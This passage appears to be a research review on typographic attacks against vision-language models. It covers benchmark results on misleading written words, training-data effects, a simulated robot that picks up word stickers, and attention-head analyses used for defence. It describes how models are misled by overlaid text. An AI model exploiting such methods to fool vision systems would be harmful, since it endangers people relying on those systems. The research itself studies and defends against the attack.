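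This probably overstates how much CLIP depends on text in ordinary web images, because every pair had already passed a filter based on CLIP scores, and some must have passed only because of their text. CC12M, which was not filtered with CLIP, has less repetition, with about 6% of its caption words visible in the image. Fewer of its images contain text, but even among those that do, the rate is 16%, compared with 28% in LAION-2B.

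To see what such captions teach, Lin's team trained new CLIP models on different selections of 3 million pairs from LAION-2B and tested their zero-shot accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures:

| Training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 20.4% | 13.1% |
| No text in any image | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Text in every image | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| Text in every image, none of it repeated in the caption | 19.3% | 13.2% |
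| Text in every image, including every word of the caption | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The images in the fourth row all contained text, yet the models trained on them learned to recognise objects about as well as those trained on a random selection. So text in the images does little harm unless the captions repeat it. The last row is harder to interpret, because captions that appear in full in the image tend to be short, and many probably contain a title or slogan that doesn't describe any object.

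Models trained on images with text were also better at matching pictures of words to the corresponding text. The team saw a similar trade-off in BLIP, a model that can answer questions. Pretraining BLIP on images with text instead of random images raised its accuracy from 15.4% to 19.1% on questions that require reading, but lowered it from 71.1% to 68.9% on questions about ordinary photographs.

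None of these experiments put a misleading word on a photograph, so it is an inference that models that read text better are misled by it more, and it doesn't always hold. Lin and colleagues found that a ViT-B-32 trained on LAION-2B matched pictures of words to their text more strongly than OpenAI's ViT-B-32, with average similarities of 0.368 and 0.317, and concluded that it was more biased towards text. But on SCAM's handwritten notes, the LAION model scored 74.7% and OpenAI's scored 60.8%. Similarity scores from two separately trained models may not be on the same scale. A model that reads better can also be misled less if it has become better at recognising the object too.

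### How the choice of training data affects accuracy

SCAM provides a more direct test, because Westerhoff and colleagues included many models that share an architecture but learned from different data. Several were trained on differently filtered versions of CommonPool, a large pool of captioned web images. The table shows accuracy on images with handwritten words for two encoders. Judging by their names, the ViT-B-16 models processed about 1 billion examples in training and the ViT-L-14 models about 13 billion.

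| Filter | ViT-B-16, 1 billion examples | ViT-L-14, 13 billion examples |
|---|---|---|
| Captions related to ImageNet classes | 91.8% | |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 91.0% | |
| Basic rules | 90.1% | |
| None | 88.7% | 74.7% |
| DataComp's selection | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| LAION's rules | 79.2% | 74.9% |
| High CLIP similarity | 71.2% | 57.6% |

All of these models scored between 97% and 100% with blank notes. Choosing pairs by CLIP similarity lowered accuracy with handwritten words by about 17 points for both encoders, compared with no filter. We would expect this drop from Lin's findings. If CLIP gives high scores to captions that repeat words visible in the image, a filter based on those scores will select such captions, and a model trained on them will learn to read. The scores came from OpenAI's ViT-L-14, which itself got only 40% right on SCAM.

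LAION's rules seem to affect the two encoders differently, since they lowered the smaller encoder's score by over 9 points and left the larger one's unchanged. On images with printed words, however, they lowered accuracy for both, by 16 and 9 points respectively.

The amount of training matters too. The ViT-B-16 models that Westerhoff and colleagues use to show the effect of data have scores from 68.4% to 91.8%. The lowest score belongs to a DataComp model that processed 13 billion examples, while DataComp's selection gave 80.1% with 1 billion examples. Part of the range therefore comes from scale rather than filtering.

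Two versions of a larger encoder, ViT-g-14, give a fairly clean comparison because both were trained on LAION-2B. The one that processed 12 billion examples in training scored 69.3%, and the one that processed 34 billion scored 61.9%.

With very little training, models seem to recognise objects before they learn to read. A ViT-B-32 trained on 128 million examples from the unfiltered pool got 88% right with blank notes and 90% with handwritten words. Such a model is not robust in any useful sense. Even with ten times as much unfiltered data, a model that Lin and colleagues tested reached only 45.9% on ImageNet, compared with 66.6% for the ViT-B-32 trained on LAION-2B. This weakness does not show up on SCAM because choosing between two labels is easy.

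Training on more data can leave a model's robustness unchanged or even improve it. LAION-2B is about five times as large as the earlier LAION-400M, but ViT-B-16 scored 69% with either, and ViT-B-32 scored 11 points higher with the larger one. The language of the data may matter too. A SigLIP model trained on multilingual data scored 89.7%, while the standard version with the same patch size and input size scored 81.0%. SCAM's words are all English, so a model that saw less English text may have learned to read them less well, and words in other languages might mislead it more.

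### Does curation help?

Qraitem and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that curation has a minimal effect. In their tests, models trained on DataComp resisted web artifacts only slightly better than models trained on LAION.

The two studies mostly agree when compared on the same data. In SCAM, ViT-B-16 scored 68.4% when trained on the larger DataComp set and 69% when trained on LAION, so this change in data made almost no difference there either. The large differences in SCAM are between filters that Qraitem's team did not test. LAION is also a poor example of uncurated data, since its makers filtered it by CLIP similarity.

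Curation can therefore matter a great deal, depending on what it selects. DataComp's filtering is designed to improve accuracy on standard tests, as Qraitem and colleagues point out, and doesn't specifically remove logos or captions that repeat visible text. Lin and colleagues removed every image in which their software found text, then trained a model on about 107 million of the remaining pairs. That model matched pictures of words to their text much more weakly, with an average similarity of 0.163. It scored 52.6% on ImageNet, below OpenAI's 63.3%, but it was trained on about a quarter as much data. OpenAI's models are among the most easily misled in SCAM, but nobody can make the same check on their training images because the images are not public.

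### CLIP's objective and SigLIP's

CLIP learns to pick the right caption from a batch, while SigLIP learns to judge separately whether each image and caption belong together. Westerhoff and colleagues compared the two objectives using models trained on the same multilingual caption data. On images with handwritten words, SigLIP scored 75.8% and CLIP scored 69.0%.

Each of these averages covers just two models. The smaller pair scored nearly the same, at 77.7% and 76.7%, while the larger pair scored 73.9% and 61.4%. SigLIP's lead was much bigger with printed words, at 14 points for the smaller pair and 27 for the larger.

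The comparison probably doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because these models appear to reuse image encoders already trained on other data. If so, the SigLIP encoders would differ from the others in more than their objective. The same problem affects the web-artifact study, in which SigLIP was moderately harder to mislead than OpenAI's CLIP. Qraitem and colleagues suggest that SigLIP's separate yes-or-no decisions may reinforce spurious correlations less. They may be right, but OpenAI's CLIP does badly even compared with other CLIP models, so it is a weak baseline.

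### Patch size and encoder size

Qraitem's team found that text misled larger encoders more easily, and attributed this to their greater ability to read. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable relation between size and accuracy on SCAM. But Qraitem's team tested only ViT-B-32, ViT-B-16 and ViT-L-14, whose patches are 32, 16 and 14 pixels wide, so each step up in their comparison also makes the patches smaller.

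SCAM includes these three encoders with six sets of training data, which helps to separate the two explanations. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 are about equally large, so the main difference between them is the patch width. ViT-L-14 is several times larger than ViT-B-16, while its patches are only slightly smaller. These are the accuracies with handwritten words:

| Training data | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
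|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | 60.8% | 39.7% | 40.1% |
| MetaCLIP, 400 million pairs | 77.0% | 58.7% | 57.7% |
| MetaCLIP, full set | 79.9% | 60.8% | 63.1% |
| DataComp, larger set | 79.3% | 68.4% | 60.4% |
| LAION-2B | 74.7% | 69.2% | 62.5% |
| LAION-400M | 63.5% | 69.0% | 67.0% |

Halving the patch width lowered accuracy in five of the six rows, by 5 to 21 points. The increase in encoder size was much larger, but its effect was smaller and less consistent, ranging from a gain of 2 points to a loss of 8. Patch width may therefore explain much of the apparent effect of size in the web-artifact study.

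Smaller patches plausibly help a model read. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels, or 196 of 16 by 16. A short word may fall into just one or two of the larger patches, so the model has to extract all its letters from one or two vectors. LAION-400M is the exception in the table, but its ViT-B-32 may just be a weaker model, since it also did slightly worse than its ViT-B-16 with blank notes (96.6% against 98.7%).

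Patch size also explains most of the gap between OpenAI's vision transformers and ResNets in SCAM. The transformers scored 43.6% on average and the ResNets 35.8%, but without ViT-B-32, which has the largest patches, the transformers' average would be 37.9%.

Among models with 14-pixel patches, scores show no steady trend with model size. Among those trained on LAION-2B, ViT-L, ViT-H and ViT-g scored between 61.9% and 63.0%, and the largest, ViT-bigG, scored 70.9%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* reports similar results for LAION-2B encoders. Averaged over its four test sets, accuracy with misleading text was between 51% and 56% for all five sizes, from ViT-B-16 to ViT-bigG.

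The paper also counts how often each encoder chose the written word. This share rose from 35% for ViT-B-16 to 38% for ViT-L and 45% for ViT-H, then fell to 41% and 38% for the two largest encoders. The larger encoders seem to have offset the increase with fewer other mistakes, which would keep accuracy about the same. This may explain some of the remaining disagreement between Qraitem and colleagues, who measured attack success, and Westerhoff and colleagues, who measured accuracy. However, SCAM's two-way choice leaves no room for other mistakes.

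### A robot that depends on CLIP

A classification error has practical consequences when another system acts on it. In *Not What You Asked For*, a robot in a simulated home has to find an object, pick it up and carry it somewhere else. The standard robot recognises objects with a detector that, according to the paper, is not fooled by written words. The researchers added CLIP and gave it the final decision. CLIP compared a cropped picture of each object the detector found with the name of the object the robot was looking for. The object with the highest similarity score became the target if that score reached 0.28.

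The researchers then placed a sticker with the target's name closer to the robot's starting point than the target. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 tasks (67.8%). In 37 of these it took the sticker. In the other three it took a knife in front of a partly hidden sticker, because the word was visible in the background of the cropped picture.

The robot also saved CLIP's decision in its map of the home. In several tasks, the robot saw the sticker, explored elsewhere for a few seconds, and then returned to pick it up because the map still listed it as the target.

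The system's design made it easy to mislead with stickers. A sticker with the word "cup" only had to reach a fixed threshold for matching "cup", whereas in ordinary classification it would have to match "cup" better than it matches other classes. Real targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25. A threshold high enough to exclude the stickers would have excluded the real targets too.

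The 67.8% is not an estimate for household robots in general. The 59 tasks were the only ones out of 1,199 in which, with no sticker present, the robot could do everything up to the final placement of the object. The researchers also arranged for the robot to encounter the sticker first, and they had added the component that the sticker misled. However, they got a similar misclassification from EmbCLIP, a CLIP-based navigation system built by others.

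### Larger language models

In a generative model, the language model produces the final answer, and some language models are much harder to mislead than others. The table shows the SCAM results from Westerhoff and colleagues. The B in a model's name stands for billions of parameters.

| Model | Blank notes | Handwritten words | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% | 39.1 |
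| LLaVA-1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 14.1 |
| LLaVA with Llama 3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 58.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.2% | 58.1% | 39.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 47.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 15.8 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 27.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 8.2 |
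| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 2.7 |

All four LLaVA models use the same encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336, which had an accuracy of only 33.9% by itself. Accuracy rose to 84.9% when the encoder was paired with the largest language model. The encoder's output must therefore contain enough information to identify most of the objects, even when its similarity scores are higher for the written word than for the object.

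Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that a generative model is harder to mislead when its language model is larger. The evidence is decent but rests on a few models. In both LLaVA-1.6 and Gemma 3, the middle size did no better than the smallest, and almost all the improvement came with the largest. LLaVA's 13B and 34B versions also use language models from different families, so size isn't the only difference between them. The Gemma results partly address this problem because they show the same jump within one family.

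Llama 3.2 Vision 90B is the clearest exception to the trend of larger models losing fewer points. It is more than twice as large as LLaVA-1.6 34B but lost about twice as many points. We can't tell whether GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 fit the trend, because their makers have not published the models' sizes.

The team suspects that the smaller models did poorly because their encoders are weak. That is plausible for LLaVA but less convincing for Gemma 3, which uses a SigLIP encoder. When tested alone, SigLIP models did well on SCAM, yet Gemma 3 12B did worse than LLaVA-1.6 13B.

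Reading text well doesn't seem to make a generative model more vulnerable. In the LLaVA family, the 34B version scores highest on tests that require reading text in images, and it was also the hardest to mislead. Such a model may recognise the word on a note as writing and still answer the question about the object.

### Replacing the encoder

If the encoder were the main weakness, a better one should help. Westerhoff and colleagues tested this by training a version of LLaVA-1.5 7B with an encoder from CLIPA, which has the same basic architecture as OpenAI's but was trained differently. They kept the language model, its training data and the procedure the same.

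| Test | OpenAI's encoder | CLIPA's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone, handwritten words | 33.9% | 74.8% |
| LLaVA, blank notes | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| LLaVA, handwritten words | 54.7% | 45.5% |
| LLaVA, printed words | 51.6% | 46.1% |

Switching to the encoder that was far better by itself made LLaVA slightly worse. Most of the drop in accuracy with handwritten words was a general decline, since accuracy with blank notes fell by almost as much. The words themselves lowered the original model's accuracy by 42 points and the new one's by 44, so the swap did not clearly make LLaVA more resistant to text.

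One likely reason is that the two tests use different outputs. The 74.8% is based on the single vector that CLIPA compares with class names, while LLaVA receives a separate vector for each patch. A word could have little influence on the single vector and still be easy to find in the patch vectors. The experiment also used only one small language model, and the team did not tune the training for the new encoder, so a better encoder might still help under other conditions.

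Liu, Chen and colleagues tried a similar swap in *Is Your (Reasoning) Multimodal Language Model Vulnerable Toward Distractions?* with similarly little success. They replaced LLaVA 7B's encoder with one trained to resist adversarial noise. The change improved accuracy by 0.85 points in one of four tests and lowered it slightly in the other three.

The distractions in these tests were unrelated pictures shown alongside a science question and misleading or irrelevant sentences added to the question's text, so the sizes of the drops are not comparable with those from overlays. The effect of model size is similar, though, with larger models coping better until the benefit levelled off. An added sentence lowered LLaVA's score by 5.9 points at 7B, 4.7 at 13B and 2.0 at 34B. InternVL2's drop shrank from 7.3 points at 1B to 1.2 at 8B, and was 2.4 at 26B. InternVL2's training data included the set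 from which the questions came, which may have made it look more robust than it is.

### Models released in 2026

No published test of object classification with overlaid words appears to cover a major model released in 2026. The most recent models in SCAM date from 2025. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* tests a new encoder this way, but that encoder is a research model and not a widely used product. The 97% for GPT-4o is therefore an old result, and it is reasonable to expect newer models to do at least as well on SCAM's clear photographs of everyday objects.

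GPT-5.4 still changed a third or more of its correct verdicts when Lee and colleagues printed the wrong label on real and AI-generated images. Those images often give only weak evidence for either answer, whereas a clock is easy to recognize even beside a note with "taxi" on it.

The closest test to object recognition for a 2026 model uses video. Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Text Hijacks Vision*, printed false statements on every frame of short videos and asked multiple-choice questions about objects, actions, positions and the order of events. The table shows accuracy with the false text for videos from three existing collections:

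| Model | LLaVA-Video | VideoMME | TemporalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27.8% | 28.4% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 27.6% | 34.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 50.2% | 42.6% | 26.7% |
| InternVL3.5 241B | 49.7% | 38.4% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.8% | 60.1% | 61.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did far better than the open models, but it still gave many wrong answers. Some of these are surely ordinary mistakes about difficult videos. The statements were also harder to dismiss than a stray word on a note, because Qi and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 write them to contradict the particular scene, and each directly supported one of the wrong options.

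In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, the 30B version of Qwen3-VL scored 65.0% on questions about still images with misleading text, compared with 70.1% for the 8B version and 63.0% for the 4B version. The 30B model's lower score than the 8B model's is less surprising given that it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each piece of text or image it processes. Total size can be a misleading measure for models built this way. But size doesn't explain every result in that test, since InternVL3.5 scored 58.2% at 8B and 53.1% at 14B.

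## What do these errors show about the visual features models rely on?

If a model shown a clock beside a blank note answers "clock", but answers "taxi" when that word is written on the note, it must have used the word, because nothing else changed. The same reasoning applies to any overlay, but it shows only what the model used in the altered image.

A model that makes these errors may still classify ordinary photographs without relying on text. Few photographs of clocks contain the name of something else, so a model could recognise them all by the dial and hands and still choose a written word when the two conflict. The model may also have recognised the clock it mislabelled, since LLaVA-1.6's results on SCAM showed that an encoder can favour the written word and still pass on enough information to identify the object.

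Testing whether a model relies on text in ordinary photographs requires removing text rather than adding it. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dyslexify* while testing blurring as a defence. They ran text-detection software on pictures from 100 ImageNet classes, blurred every region where it found text, and classified the resulting pictures with five sizes of CLIP. No model's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 percentage points. Printing the name of a wrong class on each picture lowered the same models' accuracy by between 23 and 37 points. The models therefore hardly rely on text to classify these pictures, even though they are very sensitive to it.

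Most of the pictures probably contain little text, so the result may not hold for shop fronts or packaged food. Lin's team studied captioned web images and found that painting over words that also appeared in the caption clearly lowered CLIP's similarity scores. How much a model relies on text therefore depends on the images as well as on the model.

### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

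*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) gave the first explanation of typographic attacks based on a model's internal workings. Goh's team studied individual neurons in CLIP's vision encoder by finding the images that activated each one most, generating images that would activate it even more, and feeding the encoder pictures of English words. One neuron responded to photographs of Spider-Man and of spiders, to comic drawings, and to the printed word "spider". Another responded to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The researchers compared these neurons to ones in the human brain that respond to a particular celebrity's photograph, drawing and written name.

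Neurons that respond to both an object and its written name may explain why a model can mistake an apple labeled "iPod" for an iPod. If the word activates some of the same units as a picture of an iPod, later processing steps receive similar input in both cases. But the overlap is only partial, and neurons that respond to particular strings of letters could help the model distinguish a written word from an object.

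The team also compared the encoder's vectors for pictures of words, after subtracting the average over many words. The nearest neighbours of "xbox" included "Nintendo" and "Playstation", which are related in meaning, but also "Box" and "Lightbox", which only look similar. The neighbours of "France" included both "Paris" and the misspelling "Pairs". The encoder apparently encodes both meaning and spelling, which fits the success of misspelt overlays such as "senors".

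Most of this evidence is correlational. A neuron may respond to both spiders and the word "spider" without causing a misclassification. The researchers chose attack words such as "trash" by looking at neurons, and the attacks worked, but the words could have acted through other neurons. In a more direct test, they raised the activation of individual neurons on a blank image, and the score for a corresponding emotion word went up. This shows that these neurons can affect CLIP's output, but not that they cause mistakes about objects. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported causal evidence from a different kind of network, a language transformer, where changing the activity of such neurons could remove concepts from image captions.

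### Separating written words from objects

*Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) tested whether a simple operation could separate words from objects in CLIP's final image vector. If the vector mixed the two completely, no such operation could remove one and keep the other.

The first test measured how closely CLIP's vision encoder associates an object with its written name. It compared ImageNet photographs with pictures of the printed class names, rather than with the text encoder's output for those names. CLIP matched 10.6% of the photographs to the right name, compared with 0.1% expected by chance and 56.7% when it used the text encoder. The vision encoder's output for a printed name therefore resembles its output for the object, but not very closely.

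CLIP could also match pictures of random letter strings to the same strings as text. With 20,000 strings to choose from, it found the right one 61.8% of the time, compared with 76.4% for real words. Random strings have no meaning, so CLIP must recognise letters at least partly independently of a word's meaning.

The team then trained a matrix $W$ that converts CLIP's vectors of 512 numbers into shorter ones. To make a version that ignores text, they trained $W$ to move the vector for a photograph with a word printed on it towards the vector for the same photograph without the word, and away from the vector for the word itself. They trained a version that specialises in text in roughly the opposite way. A penalty on $\|I - WW^T\|$ kept the directions that $W$ selects close to perpendicular, so $W$ mostly selected parts of the original space without distorting them.

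| Test | Original CLIP (512 numbers) | Text version (64 numbers) | Object version (256 numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 56.7% | 0.2% | 50.4% |
| The same photographs with printed strings | 33.0% | 0.1% | 40.6% |
| Matching printed real words to text | 76.3% | 91.9% | 1.4% |
| Matching printed nonsense to text | 61.9% | 88.2% | 0.1% |

The text version reads better than CLIP but is useless for recognizing objects, while the object version can barely read. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes, the object version raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2%, though its training used only digital text.

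Materzyńska and colleagues' results show that the two kinds of information lie in largely different directions of the vector. Their method does not separate the two abilities as cleanly as they conclude, though, since the object version lost 6 points on ordinary photographs and another 10 when the photographs had text on them.

This raises the question of why CLIP still confuses them. One reason may be that its similarity score adds everything up. Leaving aside the division by the vectors' lengths, and assuming the separation were perfect, one could split the score for an image vector $v$ and a class text $t$ into

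$$v \cdot t = v_{\text{object}} \cdot t_{\text{object}} + v_{\text{written}} \cdot t_{\text{written}}.$$

The clock would raise the first term for "clock", and the note would raise the second term for "taxi". If the note's contribution were larger, the model would choose "taxi" even though the vector did not represent the clock as a taxi. On this account, the mistake comes from comparing the image with a text that doesn't specify whether "taxi" should appear as an object or as a written word.

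### Following text through the encoder

The matrix acts on the finished image vector. Hufe and colleagues looked for the parts of the encoder that add information about text to that vector. CLIP's vision transformers have a vector for each image patch and another, called the class token, that belongs to no patch. In layer after layer, components called attention heads add information from the patches to the class token, and the model finally turns the class token into the image vector that it compares with class names. Each head gives the patches and the class token itself weights that add up to 1, and these weights set how much of each one's content the head adds to the class token.

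The team printed wrong class names at random positions on the ImageNet pictures. After every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the class token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. Accuracy for objects improved gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy for words stayed low through the early layers and then rose steeply in the second half, exceeding 99% by the last layer in every model. The rises came mainly from the attention heads. These results show where information about the word becomes available, but a model might not use all the information a separate classifier can find.

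To find the heads responsible, the researchers printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's weight fell on it. For a single image, the score is

$$T = \frac{\sum_{j \in \text{text}} A_j}{\sum_{j} A_j},$$

where $A_j$ is the weight that the class token gives to patch $j$ in that head. A few heads had unusually high scores, all of them in the second half of the encoder. Because the text was always in the same place, a head that favours the bottom of any image would also score highly, so the score can only suggest candidates.

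The team then tested the heads one at a time, starting with the highest score. They set each head's contribution to the class token to zero and kept the change only if it improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text. They stopped when accuracy on unaltered pictures would have fallen by a full point, or after ten heads in a row had failed to help. The table compares the results on ImageNet pictures with those from blurring the text.

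| Encoder | Heads removed | No added text | Misleading text | Text, heads removed | Text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Removing at most about a tenth of the heads recovered 60% to 73% of the lost accuracy. Blurring the word shows how much accuracy a model could regain by not reading it, but only roughly, because the blurred patch still hides part of the picture. For ViT-B, removing eight heads achieved over 90% of the improvement from blurring. For ViT-G, removing 29 heads achieved only two thirds of it, so much of the text's influence must reach the class token in other ways.

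Accuracy on pictures without added text changed by less than a point for all five models. Reading got much worse, with accuracy at matching pictures of single words to a short list of candidates falling from 55.5% to 25.0% for ViT-B and from 74.8% to 54.5% for ViT-bigG. The heads therefore matter for reading but hardly at all for recognising ImageNet objects. The larger models could still read about half the words, so some of their reading must depend on other parts.

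Removing the heads also raised accuracy on the photographs from Materzyńska's team, by 9 to 31 percentage points depending on the model. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading labels lowered accuracy on one set of melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing the heads raised it to 81.4%. The heads for this model were chosen using a separate set of skin images.

Setting a head to zero is a drastic change, and it could help for reasons unrelated to the text. The team therefore also tried a gradual one. They fixed the weight that the class token gives to itself at $\alpha$ and scaled the weights on the patches so that they added up to $1-\alpha$:

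$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\alpha,\; (1-\alpha)\frac{A^*}{\|A^*\|}\right].$$

Here $A^*$ is the list of patch weights and $\|A^*\|$ is their sum. In the selected heads, raising $\alpha$ made the attacks less effective and lowering it made them more effective. This is good evidence that the word's influence passes from the patches to the class token through these heads. (One figure caption in the paper states the opposite effect of $\alpha$, but the formula supports the main text.)

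The heads are also active in ordinary images. The highest-scoring head in ViT-B gave more weight to the image patches when a picture contained printed text. It also responded strongly to a separate group of unaltered ImageNet pictures, which turned out to contain watermarks and copyright notices. The encoder therefore processes text even when nobody added it as an attack, although blurring such text barely changes its classifications.

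### What the heads copy

An attention head may give text a large weight without copying anything distinctive from it. The method in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* accounts for both the weight and the content the head copies.

Each head computes a content vector $v_j$ for every patch and adds up these vectors according to the weights. The researchers choose a random direction $u$ in the space of these vectors and measure how far each patch points along it, $V_j = v_j \cdot u$. The head's total output in that direction is $F = \sum_j A_j V_j$. They then calculate how much $F$ would change if the head slightly increased its preference for patch $j$, expressed by a score $s_j$ before the softmax:

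$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F).$$

A made-up example with two patches shows how this attribution differs from the score in *Dyslexify*. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to a patch with text and 0.4 to a patch without. If only the text points along $u$, with $V = 1$ for the text and 0 for the other patch, then $F = 0.6$ and the text gets an attribution of $0.6 \times (1 - 0.6) = 0.24$. If both patches have $V = 1$, then $F = 1$ and the text gets an attribution of zero, because it contributes nothing that the other patch doesn't. The *Dyslexify* score would be the same in both cases, because the weight on the text is 0.6 in each.

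For each head, the method averages the positive attributions over patches with text, $M_{\text{text}}$, and over the other patches, $M_{\text{other}}$. The head's score is $M_{\text{text}}/(M_{\text{text}} + M_{\text{other}})$, averaged over many random directions and images. The method selects heads only from the last fifth of the layers, choosing those that score at least one standard deviation above the others in the same layer. It needs 1,280 images with added text but no labels. The text can appear along any edge, which avoids the problem of text that is always at the bottom.

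Random directions seem a strange way to find a concept such as "text". The paper's argument is that with enough of them, at least one should line up well with it. If each direction succeeds with probability $p$, reaching an overall probability $P$ of at least one success takes

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

directions. With $p = 1\%$, a 95% chance requires 299. The method uses 16 directions for each dimension of the head, or 1,024 for a head with 64 dimensions. But this argument only shows that a good direction is likely to be among them, while the head's score is an average over all the directions, good and bad. The better support for the method comes from what happens when the researchers change the selected heads.

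They did this by making the class token attend only to itself in those heads, so that it received no information from the patches. One test used ImageNet pictures with realistic text added by an image editor, such as neon signs, billboards and speech balloons. Averaged over five encoders, accuracy rose from 57.7% to 77.0%, and the share of pictures that the models assigned to the written class fell from 34.0% to 10.1%. Across all four test sets, accuracy rose by 7.7 to 36.1 points. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 0.2 to 0.9 points.

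A few attention heads can account for much of the effect of misleading text. On a set of 1,000 images with such text, ViT-H scored 53.4%. Changing only four heads raised the score to 66.5%, and changing 15 raised it to 76.3%. Changing 24 heads brought no further improvement (75.9%).

The method outperformed *Dyslexify* by an average of 6.1 points when both used the same small amount of data. On the three sets for which Hufe and colleagues published results using far more data, the advantage was about 4.6 points. The paper doesn't report how many heads the two methods have in common. But both found small groups of heads whose removal had similar effects, so the result probably isn't specific to one selection method.

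For generative models, the evidence is much weaker. The researchers removed the selected heads' output for every patch in the vision encoders of seven models, because many of these encoders have no class token. On questions about images with misleading text, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 1.6 points for three sizes of Qwen3-VL, by 1.5 and 1.7 for two sizes of Gemma 3, and by 0.2 and 0.0 for two sizes of InternVL3.5. On clean images, the same change shifted accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.6 points, so in some cases the benefit is hard to distinguish from the side effects, although the abstract describes the gains as substantial.

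The gains may be small because the language model can still recover the text from the patch vectors. Hufe and colleagues expect the same limitation for their method, which changes only the class token. The heads that explain most of CLIP's errors may therefore explain few of the errors in a generative model.

### Does text attract attention?

Cheng and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, attributing typographic attacks to "the attraction of attention caused by the inserted typographic text". Their evidence includes heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses derivatives to colour the parts of an image that contribute most to a chosen score. For a photograph of a cat with the word "dog" on it, the map for a text about a cat was brightest on the cat's face, while the map for a text about a dog was brightest on the word.

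These maps show which region supports which answer, but they don't show that the word kept the encoder from recognising the cat. If the chosen score is the similarity to "dog", the word is the only thing in the picture that could support it, so the map should be bright there whether or not the encoder also recognised the cat.

The team also found that the maps changed with the wording of the text options, and concluded that the text guides the vision encoder's attention. That can't be right for CLIP, because its two encoders work separately. The vision encoder computes the same attention weights and output vector for an image whatever text the image is compared with. Changing the text changes only the score and the derivatives that Grad-CAM displays. LLaVA's vision encoder also runs before the language model processes the question, so a different question can change which patch vectors the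 language model uses, but not how the encoder computes them.

The experiments on heads support a narrower version of the claim. Some heads give text a large weight, and reducing that weight makes attacks less effective. But in the edited images of *QuISE*, meaningless characters did much less harm than misleading words. If the main problem were that text took attention away from the object, any conspicuous text should do similar harm. More detailed prompts can also recover the right class from the same image, so the model can still recognise the object. The heads seem to add information about the word to the existing information about the object.

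An ablation removes part of a model and measures the result, so it can test a causal claim, which a heat map cannot do. However, removing a head also removes everything else that head carries, and the remaining parts then receive input they never had in training. In these experiments, accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, so general damage to the encoder is unlikely to explain the results.

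### Sharp outlines and soft shading

Knowing which heads carry text does not show which parts of a letter the model uses. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, from September 2026, tests this with DecoyBench, 300 images that each contain two texts in the same place. Thin, sharp lines outline the letters of one text, and soft shading forms the letters of the other. In one example, the outlines spell "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading spells "HAPPY HUMAN".

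Ten people and six generative models transcribed the texts. The models included GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The table shows how often they got a whole text exactly right when the images were 512 or 64 pixels wide. The ranges for the models cover two prompts, a simple one and one that explained the two layers.

| Width | Text | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 pixels | Sharp outlines | 99.7% | 80.3% to 99.7% |
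| 512 pixels | Soft shading | 96.3% | 0% to 1.0% |
| 64 pixels | Sharp outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 pixels | Soft shading | 98.7% | 93.7% to 100% |

People read both texts in 96% of the larger images. The models almost never read the shaded one, even when prompted to ignore the outlines and look for it. This prompt led the two Gemini models to give two texts for most images, but the second was usually unrelated to the shaded text. Sometimes a few letters were right and the model had apparently guessed the rest.

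Shrinking the images reversed the result, because the thin lines disappeared and the shading stayed. So the models can recognise letters made of shading, at least when the letters are small and have no outlines on top. The researchers suggest that models rely more on fine contours when both fine and coarse patterns are present.

That is plausible, but the models might also struggle to read large, blurry letters at 512 pixels even without outlines, and shrinking the letters may help only because it makes them more compact. The team never showed either text by itself at that size. Showing only the shading at full size would test this explanation, as would blurring the images without shrinking them. The images also use only one style of lettering.

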